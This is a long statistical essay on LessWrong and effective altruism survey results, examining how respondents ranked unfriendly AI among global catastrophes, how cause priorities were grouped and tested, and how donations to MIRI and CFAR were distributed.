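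The respondents were also largely new to the movement. A reader of the 2015 results pointed out that 37% of respondents had first become involved that year and another 24% in 2014. So most of the sample had little or no chance to take part in the previous survey, and LessWrong's share could fall simply because newcomers were finding effective altruism in other ways. Another reader noted that GiveWell now had the highest count for deeper involvement, where LessWrong had ranked first the year before.

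Later surveys provide a further check because they asked respondents when they had joined. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* shows LessWrong among the top three first contacts for people who joined between 2009 and 2015, but outside the top five for those who joined in 2016. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* similarly shows very large shares for LessWrong until about 2015 and a decline after that. By 2017, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism were helping to distribute the survey, so these results depend less on LessWrong's publicity than the 2014 figure did. But Slate Star Codex also helped, and its readers overlapped heavily with LessWrong's.

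Both later surveys could reach only people who were still involved, and they relied on memories that were sometimes more than five years old. Mulcahy and colleagues warned that someone who had come across effective altruism in several places within a short time might not be able to say which came first. That would be common among people who read LessWrong, followed its links to GiveWell and had friends who did the same.

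## How LessWrong readers ranked AI among possible catastrophes

LessWrong sent many people into effective altruism, and its users had discussed unfriendly AI from the start. But in each year from 2011 to 2014, fewer than one in six of its survey respondents named AI as the most likely global catastrophe, and more named a bioengineered pandemic. This ranking is weaker evidence of their priorities than it looks, because Alexander asked which disaster was most likely, not which most deserved attention.

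### Four years of votes

Alexander listed eight disasters and had each respondent choose one.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 | 272 | 374 | 310 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 | 233 | 244 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 | 210 | 239 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 | 251 | 218 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 | 175 | 151 |
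| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 | 145 | 113 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 | 57 | 47 |
| Asteroid strike | 46 | 43 | 65 | 64 |
| Chose one of the eight | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 |
| Bioengineered pandemic, share of all respondents | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| AI, share of all respondents | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| AI, share of those who chose one of the eight | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |

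Two discrepancies in the published percentages do not change the ranking. *2011 Survey Results* gives environmental collapse 12.3%, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%. The 2012 percentages fit a total of about 1,185 respondents, not the 1,195 Alexander reported.

The gap between AI and bioengineered pandemics was 14 votes in 2011. In a random sample of that size, the standard error of the gap would be about 19 votes, so the two were effectively tied. The gap grew to 112 votes in 2012 and 141 in 2013, then fell to 66 in 2014. All three of these gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. AI came second in 2011 and 2014 and third in the other two years, behind environmental collapse. These rankings mean little, because from 2012 onwards AI, nuclear war and environmental collapse were within about 40 votes of one another.

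Few people skipped the question. *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* notes, from an analysis of the 2014 data, that people answered fewer questions as they neared the end of the form and tended to skip tricky ones. But 92% of respondents that year chose one of the eight disasters, while more than a fifth didn't say whether they identified as effective altruists.

### Two pandemics, one AI

The list had two options for pandemics and one for AI. Together, the pandemic options received 283 votes in 2011, 371 in 2012, 519 in 2013 and 423 in 2014, or between 26% and 32% of respondents. That was 1.6 times as many votes as AI received in 2011 and 2.3 times as many in 2012. The near-tie in 2011 therefore occurred only because Alexander had split the pandemic vote.

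Even these totals are minimums, because a single pandemic option could have taken votes from the other options, including AI, but could not have lost any to them. For example, someone who put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, an engineered pandemic at 4% and a natural pandemic at 3% would vote for nuclear war on Alexander's list. If the list combined the two kinds of pandemic, the same person would vote for pandemics, at 7%.

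The list may also have changed while the 2011 survey was open. Two respondents complained that they could not choose societal, economic or political collapse, yet economic and political collapse received 134 votes. Alexander revised the form after the first 104 responses, partly in response to readers' comments, and may have added the option then. If so, some of the earliest respondents had to vote for their second choice.

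Some disasters fit more than one category. A reader of the 2013 results asked people who had voted for AI why they did not fear nanotechnology or biotechnology more. The reader argued that long before anyone built a fully general AI, hostile humans could use simpler AI tools to develop those technologies and kill people with them. A respondent who expected this could reasonably have voted for AI, nanotechnology or an engineered pandemic. A 2011 respondent thought nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics were both far more likely than anything else on the list and regretted having no way to say so.

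### What "most likely" leaves out

The 2011 and 2012 surveys both asked people which disaster they thought was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Alexander published the exact question with the 2012 results, and a reader arguing about the 2011 figures had quoted it in the same words a year earlier. Alexander's summary of the 2011 results describes engineered pandemics as the "most feared" existential risk, although the question was about likelihood.

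The 2009 survey may have asked which existential risk was most severe, while later surveys asked which was most likely. If so, the votes are not comparable. One reader of the 2009 data was puzzled by a respondent who considered an asteroid strike the most severe risk but gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. Those answers need not conflict if the question was about severity, because an asteroid could be the deadliest disaster on the list even if nuclear war was much more likely.

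Under the wording used from 2011, a disaster that kills 91% of people counts the same as one that kills everybody, events after 2100 don't count, and respondents aren't asked whether more effort would help. Someone could vote for a pandemic and still consider AI the more important problem for any of these reasons. The following figures are invented except for the pandemic spending, which comes from a reader's estimate of annual US biosecurity spending in the comments on *2014 Survey Results*.

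| | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that such a disaster leaves no survivors | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of human extinction before 2100 | 0.12% | 3.6% |
| Chance of killing over 90% of humanity after 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Yearly spending on prevention | $6 billion | $10 million |

A respondent who believed these figures would have to answer "bioengineered pandemic", because its figure is 6% and AI's is 4%. But they would think AI 30 times as likely as a bioengineered pandemic to cause human extinction this century (3.6% against 0.12%), and also more likely to kill nine tenths of humanity at some point (10% against 7%).

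How little is already spent on a problem could matter even more. Suppose doubling yearly spending on either problem would cut its risk before 2100 by a tenth. For pandemics, an extra $6 billion would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, or 0.0001 points per million dollars. For AI, an extra $10 million would lower it by 0.4 points, or 0.04 points per million. A dollar spent on AI would reduce risk 400 times as much as one spent on pandemics, even though AI was the less likely disaster.

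Readers made all three of these arguments. One wrote in 2011 that a person might think unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad. Another said that anyone who doubted AI would be that advanced by 2100 would naturally vote for something else. In 2012 a reader wrote that humanity might recover from losing 95% of its people and go on to settle the galaxy, while a disaster that killed only 5% might permanently prevent that. The survey would not have counted the smaller disaster as a catastrophe.

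Readers discussed the argument from neglect in 2014, after one complained that pandemics had topped the list again and that the community had done almost nothing about them. Another replied that pandemics might be the largest risk, but that a typical LessWrong reader could add little to the work of bodies such as the World Health Organization and should work on less crowded problems. The reply was that anyone can donate money. A third reader thought that effective altruists were already reducing the risk by fighting poverty and disease. The first reader accepted this, but thought there were probably faster ways to prevent a pandemic.

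Another argument for working on AI did not depend on unfriendly AI being a likely disaster. A friendly AI, meaning a very capable one whose goals were good for people, might be the best protection against everything else on the list. One reader imagined a world in which some other danger was certain to kill everyone in 2100 unless a friendly AI prevented it. AI research would be the only way to survive in that world, even though unfriendly AI would never be the cause of death. The objection was that if a friendly AI would take 50 years to build and another disaster might strike within 20, someone would have to deal with the other disaster first.

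We can also tell very little from a single vote about how likely the respondent thought an AI catastrophe was. In every survey the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, which leaves 20% to divide among the disasters. Suppose the eight options are the only possibilities and no two happen together. Then someone with that median estimate who voted for AI must have given it at least 2.5%, an eighth of the total, while someone with the same estimate who voted for a pandemic could have given AI almost 10%, nearly four times as much.

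### Did the Singularity Institute fail to persuade its readers?

One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute. By the reader's count, 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most worrying risk. The reader wondered whether the subject was too difficult, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the respondents were right.

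The vote counts give this reading some support. The 38.5% who knew Yudkowsky's writing best were 420 people, and 180 respondents voted for AI as the most likely catastrophe before 2100. Even if all 180 were among those 420, the other 240 (57%) voted for something else.

But they could have agreed with the institute and still voted for something else. Other readers replied that the Sequences present unfriendly AI as a serious risk without claiming that it is the most likely one. The survey also asked when the Singularity would happen, meaning roughly the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and technology starts to change very fast. The median answer was 2080, and a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later. People who gave those later dates also had reason to expect some other disaster first, however dangerous they thought AI would eventually be.

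Someone else remarked that if 83.5% had voted for AI, critics would have called it groupthink. That is a fair objection to using the figure to judge the forum, whether favorably or unfavorably. If readers had given AI no thought before visiting the forum, 16.5% could be a considerable success. But they may have come because they were already worried about AI, and a single survey of the forum's readers cannot show which explanation is right.

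A commenter on the 2011 results combined three measures of attachment to LessWrong into one score: karma (the points users earn when others vote for their posts and comments), how much of the Sequences people had read, and how long they had been in the community. Among the 822 people who had answered at least one of the probability questions in percentages rather than decimals, those with higher scores more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and expected the Singularity sooner.

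All three differences had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a hundred tries. The pattern held when the commenter left out time in the community and used only karma and the Sequences, so it was not just a difference between the forum's first members and those who joined later.

This is some evidence that the institute's arguments made an impression on the people who read them. It does not establish that the arguments changed anyone's mind, because people already worried about AI had more reason to finish a long series of posts by someone who shared the worry. The commenter also didn't say how large the difference was, so AI's share among the most committed readers could have been 20% or 40%. For questions with several options, they tested for an overall difference and then judged by eye which options accounted for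 it.

### Agreement with MIRI's mission

In 2014 Alexander asked readers to rate the mission and effectiveness of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mission averaged 3.90 among 1,412 respondents, with a median of 4, and effectiveness averaged 3.23 among 1,336, with a median of 3. Readers approved of the mission about as much as of a basic income, which averaged 3.94 on the same scale.

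These ratings show that at least 462 people agreed with MIRI's mission but did not name AI as the most likely catastrophe. The median rating was 4, so at least 706 people gave the mission a 4 or a 5, and only 244 people voted for AI that year. At least a quarter of those who answered, or 353 people, gave the mission a 5, so at least 109 of them did not vote for AI.

That is good evidence that the catastrophe vote doesn't measure support for AI work. It is weaker evidence that people weighed extinction and neglect, as the invented respondent did. Agreeing with a mission takes no effort or sacrifice, and someone could think it sensible for a small charity to study AI without considering AI the world's most important problem.

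Confidence in MIRI's effectiveness was lower. The average of 3.23 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and some people may have chosen 3 because they had no idea how effective MIRI was. The question about its mission also got 76 more answers than the one about its effectiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.395 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). People who liked the mission tended to rate MIRI as more effective, but many must have liked the mission without being convinced that MIRI was effective.

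Approval of the mission also correlated with the probability people gave to other ideas common on the forum: someone now alive reaching the age of 1,000 (0.293), the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (0.263), and cryonics working (0.223). Alexander suspected that a single factor, which he called agreeing with the Sequences, explained these answers. If he was right, some of MIRI's support reflected general sympathy with Yudkowsky's views rather than judgements about AI.

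### A label that reversed the question

In one result that did not fit Alexander's factor, belief in global catastrophe seemed to go with less support for MIRI, an organisation that exists to prevent such a catastrophe. The belief had a correlation of −0.174 with approval of MIRI's mission and −0.132 with donations to MIRI and CFAR. Alexander called this weird, but it almost certainly happened because the question's label was the wrong way round.

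Respondents estimated the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, so a high answer was optimistic. Alexander's first three results posts make this clear, but the label in the next two suggests the opposite.

| Survey | What the results say the figure is | Mean | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Chance of no catastrophe | 73.1% | 80% | not given |
| 2011 | Chance of no catastrophe | 67.6% | 80% | 50–90% |
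| 2012 | Chance of no catastrophe | 71.1% | 80% | 55–90% |
| 2013 | "Global catastrophic risk" | 72.9% | 80% | 60–95% |
| 2014 | "Global catastrophic risk" | 72.1% | 80% | 55–90% |

If the labels for 2013 and 2014 were correct, the typical reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have jumped from 20% to 80% in one year. Nobody remarked on such a change, and the new figures would have almost exactly matched the old figures for survival by coincidence. It is far more likely that Alexander kept asking the same question and labeled the answers with the short title of the column in his data.

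The survey forms themselves had a title that didn't match the question. A person taking the 2011 survey asked whether the title "p(xrisk)" should be "p(NOT xrisk)", and worried that people in a hurry would misread it. More than a decade later, someone taking a new edition complained that the question under "P(Global catastrophic risk)" was the opposite of its title. When the wording came up again in 2024, someone replied that the historical version had the same mismatch.

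With the label corrected, the correlations change sign. People who thought a catastrophe more likely approved of MIRI's mission slightly more and gave slightly more to MIRI and CFAR, as one would expect. The relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.174 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This is unsurprising because the question covered every kind of catastrophe, and someone worried mainly about nuclear war had no particular reason to support AI research.

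The same mistake affected the 2013 results. People who gave higher odds to extreme longevity or to a simulation gave humanity lower odds of avoiding a catastrophe. The 2013 post instead describes a group who believed in cryonics, extreme longevity and the simulation hypothesis (the idea that we live inside a computer) and who, "weirdly", believed less in catastrophic risk. People who expected humanity to avoid catastrophe also tended to reject the "great stagnation", the theory that technological progress has slowed down. The post reports the opposite, that believers in catastrophe tended to reject it, and suggests that this was because catastrophes depend on new inventions.

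Alexander seems to have made the same slip in 2011, even though he reported the average correctly. He wrote that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same thing last time. But in 2009 he had found that believers in aliens were more likely to think humanity would survive until 2100, and had suggested that this was because an empty universe might mean that something wipes civilisations out. The two statements agree only if the correlation he reported in 2011 is reversed.

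With the label corrected, people who were surer that humans were warming the planet would also have been surer of avoiding a catastrophe, though one might expect the opposite. The correlations were 0.156 in 2013 and 0.096 in 2014. The cause may be people who typed 0.8 when they meant 80%. Alexander had trouble with such answers in 2011, and a reader found more of them in the 2014 data. Anyone who did this throughout the form would seem to give almost no chance to either warming or survival, which would make the two beliefs look related.

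If even one respondent in a hundred answered in this way, and the two beliefs were otherwise unrelated, the 2014 correlation would be about 0.09, nearly as high as the published figure. The same mistake could not explain the results for MIRI, because people rated its mission from 1 to 5 and reported their donations in dollars.

The misleading title may also have affected the answers. Someone who read only the title and thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% would have typed 10 and been recorded as expecting a 90% chance. If the true average chance of survival was 75% and one person in twenty reversed their answer, the published average would be 72.5%. LessWrong readers may therefore have been a little more hopeful than the averages suggest. The median of 80% is more reliable, since a few reversed answers would hardly change it.

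## AI risk as a cause among effective altruists

In the 2014 effective altruism survey, 332 of the 813 effective altruists (40.8%) supported work on AI risk, which put it fifth among ten causes. In that year's LessWrong survey, 16.2% of respondents named AI as the most likely catastrophe, but they had to pick just one, whereas effective altruists could pick as many causes as they liked. The two figures therefore don't show that effective altruists worried about AI more than rationalists did.

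### Ten causes and no limit on choices

The form asked people which causes they thought they should devote resources to. AI appeared as a kind of existential risk, with separate options for other existential risks and for far-future concerns besides existential risk. Hurford and colleagues published these counts:

| Cause | Supporters | Share of 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71.2% |
| Metacharity | 422 | 51.9% |
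| Rationality | 411 | 50.6% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42.4% |
| AI risk | 332 | 40.8% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39.0% |
| Other existential risk | 301 | 37.0% |
| Animals | 296 | 36.4% |
| Politics | 291 | 35.8% |
| Far future | 233 | 28.7% |

Cause prioritisation means research into which problems most deserve attention.

The counts add up to 3,527, or about 4.3 causes per person. They measure how many people supported each cause, not how highly people ranked it. Someone who planned to give 95% of their donations to malaria nets and 5% to AI research could choose both, and would add as much to the AI total as a full-time AI researcher. In all, 683 people supported poverty, metacharity or both, so 318 must have supported both, which is three quarters of everyone who chose metacharity.

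People could care about a cause without choosing it. In the survey, 296 people chose animals as a cause, and 269 were vegetarian or vegan. About half of the vegetarians and a quarter of the vegans did not choose animals, while 8% of people who ate meat without restriction did. Diet was clearly related to the choice, but many people who cared enough about animals to change their diet still thought their resources should go elsewhere. Some people probably cared about AI risk but also thought their resources should go to other causes.

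The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. *Effective altruism survey results* reports mixed-up columns in the first 17 entries of the raw data, and Hurford confirmed that those entries were corrupted. If the errors affected the answers about causes, they could have changed any count by up to 17. AI's count was 13 below that of cause prioritisation and 15 above that of environmentalism, so AI could have come fourth or sixth. Poverty's lead is too large for the errors to have changed its first place.

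LessWrong alone can't account for the support for AI work. Even if all 255 people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong supported AI work, another 77 supporters did not name the site as their first contact. The number is probably much higher, because all 255 are unlikely to have chosen AI.

### How grouping changes the order

Hurford and colleagues compared their counts with the four focus areas from the LessWrong post. Poverty had the most supporters of any single option. But when they counted everyone who had chosen at least one of several related options, metacharity came first.

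| Focus area | Options included | Supporters of at least one | Share of 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacharity | Metacharity, rationality, cause prioritisation | 616 | 75.8% |
| Poverty | Poverty | 579 | 71.2% |
| Far future | AI risk, other existential risk, far future | 441 | 54.2% |
| Animals | Animals | 296 | 36.4% |

Grouping options into areas can raise the count only for an area with several options. Someone who cared about nuclear war but not AI would count towards the far-future area, while poverty had just one option. If the form had listed malaria, cash transfers and education separately, a few people who didn't choose "poverty" might have chosen one of those. Splitting pandemics into two options had the opposite effect on the LessWrong catastrophe question.

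One reader of the forum version of Hurford and colleagues objected to how they had presented the two rankings. The reader compared it to a survey of religion whose organisers listed Anglicans and Catholics separately, then announced that Hinduism was the most popular of the four great religions. Adding afterwards that Christianity came first if Anglicans and Catholics were combined would not be enough, the reader argued, because organisers who had chosen four categories should have sorted the answers into them before naming a winner. Hurford replied that the grouping was a matter of opinion, so he had given both versions.

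The objection is right about consistency, but it is less obvious that rationality belongs with metacharity than that Anglicans are Christians. The reader defended the grouping by arguing that all these activities aim to increase the number of altruists, improve their abilities or direct them to better projects. Someone else pointed out that this made "meta" an unusually broad term.

The rationality option also combined two causes. A reader noticed in the raw data that its full wording was "Improving rationality or science". This reader strongly supported improving science, for example by sharing data and code, but was fairly indifferent to the kind of rationality training that CFAR offered. Hurford called the omission of "or science" a mistake and promised to separate the two causes in the next survey. The figure of 411 supporters therefore doesn't measure how popular rationality training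 was on its own.

The wording could also have determined which focus area came first. The grouped total for metacharity was only 37 higher than the total for poverty. If at least 38 of the 411 people who chose rationality or science (fewer than one in ten) chose neither metacharity nor cause prioritisation, leaving out the rationality or science option would put poverty back in first place.

Of the 441 people who chose at least one of the three far-future options, 332 (75%) chose AI. The other 109 supported work on the far future or on other existential risks, but not on AI. At least 192 people, most of those who chose AI, must also have chosen other existential risks, because with any less overlap the two options would have had more than 441 different supporters.

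Gregory Lewis suggested looking for causes that the same people tended to support, instead of arguing about what the labels meant. David Moss and Jacob Schmiess later did this in *EA Survey 2020* using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying attitudes behind many answers. They found three groups of causes, which they called longtermist, meta and neartermist. Animal welfare fitted only weakly into any group. AI belonged with the longtermist causes, much as Hurford and colleagues had placed it, but the 2020 result cannot prove that people's views had the same structure in 2014.

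The grouping of causes also affected the results of later surveys. When Rethink Priorities combined AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks in the 2018 data, poverty's lead shrank substantially but did not disappear. In 2019 respondents had to choose between a few broad areas, and 41% chose the long-term future. *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 46% of the people whose top cause was climate change chose the long-term future in that question. In 2014, Hurford and colleagues had left environmentalism out of all four areas. Some of environmentalism's 317 supporters may have thought of it as a way to protect the far future, in which case the total of 441 is too low.

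### A significance test that answered the wrong question

Hurford and colleagues wrote that the LessWrong post would lead readers to expect roughly equal support for its four areas, but that poverty was the clear leader. They supported this with a t-test (p < 0.0001).

A reader objected that the test had only ruled out a hypothesis that nobody believed, that exactly the same proportion of effective altruists supported each area. With hundreds of respondents, even an unimportant difference can be statistically significant. The reader thought the ratios were more informative. Poverty, the largest area, had 579 supporters, less than twice the 296 for animals, the smallest. The reader would not have been shocked by a tenfold difference and considered the actual split roughly even.

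Hurford agreed that the test was unnecessary or misleading, but said other people had told him they preferred to see such claims backed by tests. Another commenter thought that significance testing was fine in itself and that the mistake was choosing a poor hypothesis to test.

More people chose poverty than the single metacharity option. Of the 365 people who chose only one of the two, 261 chose poverty and 104 chose metacharity, a split that chance would almost never produce if the two were equally popular. But which cause came first depends on whether we compare poverty's total with the 422 people who chose metacharity or with the 616 who chose any of the three related options, and a significance test can't settle which comparison is right.

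### Support for existential risk by referral link

If LessWrong readers favored existential risk as a cause much more than other effective altruists did, a survey that reached too many of them would overstate support for it. Hurford and colleagues grouped respondents by the link they had followed to the survey and compared the three largest groups they could identify.

| Link | Respondents | Supported existential risk | Supported poverty |
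|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| EA Facebook group | 165 | 40.0% | 75.8% |
| Personal contact | 121 | 33.9% | 71.1% |

They drew inconsistent conclusions from these figures. Their table marks the difference in support for existential risk as highly significant (p < 0.001). Just below it, they write that cause choice did not differ significantly and that, surprisingly, LessWrong users were not significantly more likely to support existential risk. Earlier, in the main text, they wrote that people from LessWrong were more likely to support it and that this was unsurprising.

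A chi-square test can check whether these three groups differ by more than chance would usually produce. The percentages correspond to 131, 66 and 41 supporters, a total of 238 out of 574 people. If support had been the same in every group, 41.5% of each would have supported existential risk as a cause.

| Link | Actual supporters | Expected supporters | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
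| LessWrong | 131 | 119.4 | 1.92 |
| EA Facebook group | 66 | 68.4 | 0.15 |
| Personal contact | 41 | 50.2 | 2.86 |
| Total | 238 | 238 | 4.93 |

Each contribution is the squared difference between the actual and expected numbers, divided by the expected number, plus the same calculation for people who did not support existential risk as a cause. With three groups and a yes-or-no answer, the test has 2 degrees of freedom, and a total of 4.93 gives a p-value of 0.085. Differences this large would appear by chance in about one in 12 surveys even if the groups had identical views. The p-value is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and far above 0.001.

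Support for poverty as a cause differed slightly more. The same calculation gives a chi-square of 5.24 and a p-value of 0.073, yet Hurford and colleagues marked that difference as not significant.

The explanation is probably in a footnote, where they say they ran their tests on all the referral categories, not just the three in the table. The other categories add 239 people, nearly all of whom had arrived by links the organisers could not trace. If the existential-risk row refers to the option for risks other than AI, which had 301 supporters in total, only 63 of these 239 people (26%) supported it. Adding them as a fourth group raises the chi-square to 21.6, with a p-value well below 0.001. Of the 239, 75% supported poverty as a cause, so they had not simply skipped the question.

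If the row referred to AI instead, the four-group test would give a p-value of about 0.15, which does not fit the table. So Hurford and colleagues probably published no breakdown of support for AI risk as a cause by referral link, though anyone could produce one from the public raw data.

Lewis thought that comparing LessWrong with everyone else might reveal more than comparing three smaller groups. Among people with a known link, 45.5% of those from LessWrong supported existential risk, compared with 37.4% of those from the Facebook group and personal contact combined. The p-value is almost exactly 0.05, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to 16 percentage points. Counting the 239 people without a known link as non-LessWrong widens the gap to 13 points and makes it clearly significant, but some of them may have been LessWrong readers whose link the organisers failed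 to record.

LessWrong's users were therefore probably somewhat more likely to support work on existential risk, as the main text says, though the three identified groups are not enough to establish this. The claim that cause choice did not differ is the hardest to defend, because a p-value of 0.085 is not evidence that the groups were the same. Referral links also identify LessWrong members imperfectly. Fewer than half of the people who used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey there, and such mixing tends to hide real differences.

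Concern about existential risk was still common outside LessWrong. Two fifths of the respondents from the Facebook group supported work on it. So did 39% of the random sample of the group's members, although that was only 11 of 28 people. These percentages do not show how much LessWrong readers raised the overall figure, because that depends on how badly the survey oversampled them.

### The 80,000 Hours ranking

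In January 2014, 80,000 Hours asked people in a survey which of the listed areas they supported by working for, donating to or volunteering for an organisation. They could choose more than one. Of the 165 active supporters of effective altruism, 138 named at least one area and 27 did not answer.

Global health came first, followed by promoting effective altruism, existential risks, ending factory farming and improving decision making. Hurford and colleagues thought this order was similar to their own ranking, which put existential risk fifth. They based that position on the 332 supporters of the AI option, because it was the more popular of their two existential-risk options.

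The 80,000 Hours survey had only one option for existential risks and the later survey had two, so a fair comparison would count everyone who chose either of the two. That number is between 332 and 441. If at least 80 people chose other existential risks but not AI, it would be at least 412, just above the 411 who chose rationality, and existential risk would rank third or higher in both surveys. The apparent disagreement could come entirely from how the two surveys divided existential risks into options.

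This ranking is some evidence that support for reducing existential risk went beyond agreeing with it on a form, since people had to have given time or money. But 80,000 Hours warned that its respondents might not be typical of effective altruists. Its survey also grouped existential risks under one option, so it doesn't show how many respondents were working on or donating to AI safety in particular.

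### Top priorities in 2015

From 2015 onwards, the effective altruism surveys asked people to rate each cause on a five-point scale. According to *EA Survey 2020*, the ratings, from lowest to highest, were no resources, not a priority, significant resources, near-top priority and top priority.

In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% of the 2,352 effective altruists called poverty the top priority. Cause prioritisation came next with 9.4%, so at most 9.4%, or about 221 people, could have chosen AI. The difference between this and the 40.8% who supported AI work in 2014 does not by itself show a fall in support, because respondents could choose several causes in 2014, while the 2015 figures count only top priorities. Someone who chose poverty, metacharity and AI in 2014 could have held the same views in 2015 and rated poverty as the top priority and AI as a near-top priority.

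Each cause's share of all the choices people made in 2014 can be roughly compared with its share of top priorities in 2015. Poverty received 16.4% of the 3,527 choices in 2014, and AI received 9.4%. If people had picked their top priority more or less at random from the causes they supported, the 2015 percentages would be similar. Poverty instead reached 37%, more than twice its 2014 share, so it seems to have been many people's first choice as well as the cause with the broadest support. AI did no better than its 2014 share would suggest, and may have done worse.

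Counting only top priorities can also exaggerate changes of mind. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 35 stopped calling poverty the top priority, but only 17 stopped rating it a top or near-top priority. By contrast, 36 people raised AI to a top or near-top priority, while 7 lowered it from that level.

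The 2015 organisers found no statistically significant differences in main cause between the groups recruited in different places, although the groups did differ in gender and meat consumption. This is only weak evidence that LessWrong readers had the same priorities as other respondents. At most 9.4% of the whole sample put AI first, so a group of 200 people with average views would have included fewer than 20 who did. A comparison of groups that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

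By 2024, AI risk had caught up with poverty as a priority. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Julie Pedersen and David Moss report that 35% of respondents rated AI risk a top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty that highly. Some respondents must have given more than one cause the top rating, because the percentages for the four leading causes add up to 101%. About 70% considered each of the two leading causes at least a near-top priority.

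## Where respondents gave their money

In the 2013 LessWrong survey, effective altruists reported giving an average of $2,503 to charity over the past year, compared with $523 for other respondents. About a third of the effective altruists' money went to MIRI or CFAR. In the 2014 effective altruism survey, the three charities with the most donors all worked on poverty, and MIRI came fourth. The two results are compatible because the LessWrong figures are amounts of money, while the 2014 ranking is by number of donors.

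Donations in all of these surveys roughly followed a pattern in which a few large gifts make up most of the money and pull the average far above the median. For example, suppose nine people each give $50 to a malaria charity and a tenth gives $5,000 to an AI charity. The malaria charity has nine times as many donors, but the AI charity receives 92% of the money. The median gift is $50 and the average is $545, although nobody gave close to $545.

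### Effective altruists and other LessWrong readers

Alexander compared the two groups using the 1,265 people who reported their donations in 2013. Multiplying his averages by the number of people gives approximate totals.

| | Effective altruists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 412 | 853 |
| Average given to all charities | $2,503 | $523 |
| Average given to MIRI or CFAR | $800 | $53 |
| MIRI and CFAR's share of the money | 32% | 10% |
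| Average given to other existential-risk charities | $16 | $2 |
| Total given to all charities | $1,031,000 | $446,000 |
| Total given to MIRI or CFAR | $330,000 | $45,000 |

Effective altruists were a third of this group, but they gave 70% of the money and 88% of what went to MIRI and CFAR. They gave an average of $1,980 more than other respondents, but only $747 of that difference went to MIRI or CFAR. Some of the $747 may have paid for rationality training instead of AI research.

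Alexander also calculated donations as a share of income. Effective altruists gave 3.5% on average and other respondents 1%. However, the counts behind these figures contradict each other. He reported that 450 of the 1,265 people had given nothing, and then that 602 of the 947 who also stated their income had given nothing. The 947 are part of the 1,265, so they cannot include more non-donors, and one commenter objected to the numbers. Rounding may be the cause. A $50 donation from an income of $37,000 is 0.14%, which becomes zero when rounded to a whole percentage.

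### A few donors behind the averages

The 2012 and 2013 surveys and *2014 Survey Results* all include average gifts to these two charities. (In 2012 MIRI was still SIAI.)

| Survey | All charity: average | All charity: median | MIRI/CFAR: average | MIRI/CFAR: standard deviation | MIRI/CFAR: largest gift, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $444 | $30 | $309 | $3,921 | $50,000 |
| 2013 | $1,181 | $50 | $307 | $4,205 | $58,000 |
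| 2014 | $1,997 | $100 | $512 | $5,517 | $60,000 |

The median and upper quartile of gifts to MIRI or CFAR were both zero every year, so at least three quarters of the people who answered gave these charities nothing.

The last column is calculated from the average gift and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gifts varied. The sum of the squared gifts cannot exceed the largest gift multiplied by the total given, so the largest gift is at least the average plus the squared standard deviation divided by the average. For 2013 that is 307 + 4,205²/307, or about $58,000. The 1,191 people who answered the question gave about $366,000 in total, so one person gave at least about 16% of it.

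That person must have been an effective altruist, because the 853 respondents who were not effective altruists gave only about $45,000 in total. Without a gift of $58,000, the effective altruists' average for MIRI and CFAR falls from $800 to about $660. Given the standard deviation, the largest gift could have been as much as about $145,000. Without a gift that size, the average would be about $450, still more than eight times the $53 for other respondents. So the difference does not depend on a single donor, though it could depend on a handful.

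The average gift to other existential-risk charities rose from $6 in 2013 to $62.50 in 2014. A few large gifts, rather than wider interest, could explain the increase. If 12 of the 980 people who answered in 2014 had each given $5,000 and the rest had given nothing, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same.

### What counted as charity

The 2012 average for charity in general almost certainly left out gifts to MIRI (then called SIAI) and CFAR, so the apparent fall in their share of donations after that year may not be real. The average given to the two organizations was 70% of the charity average in 2012 and 26% the next year. At least one person gave them about $50,000 or more in the 2012 data, but the standard deviation for charity in general was $1,152, which is too small for any answer to have exceeded about $36,000. Unless the largest donors skipped the general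 question, they must have reported their gifts to MIRI and CFAR separately.

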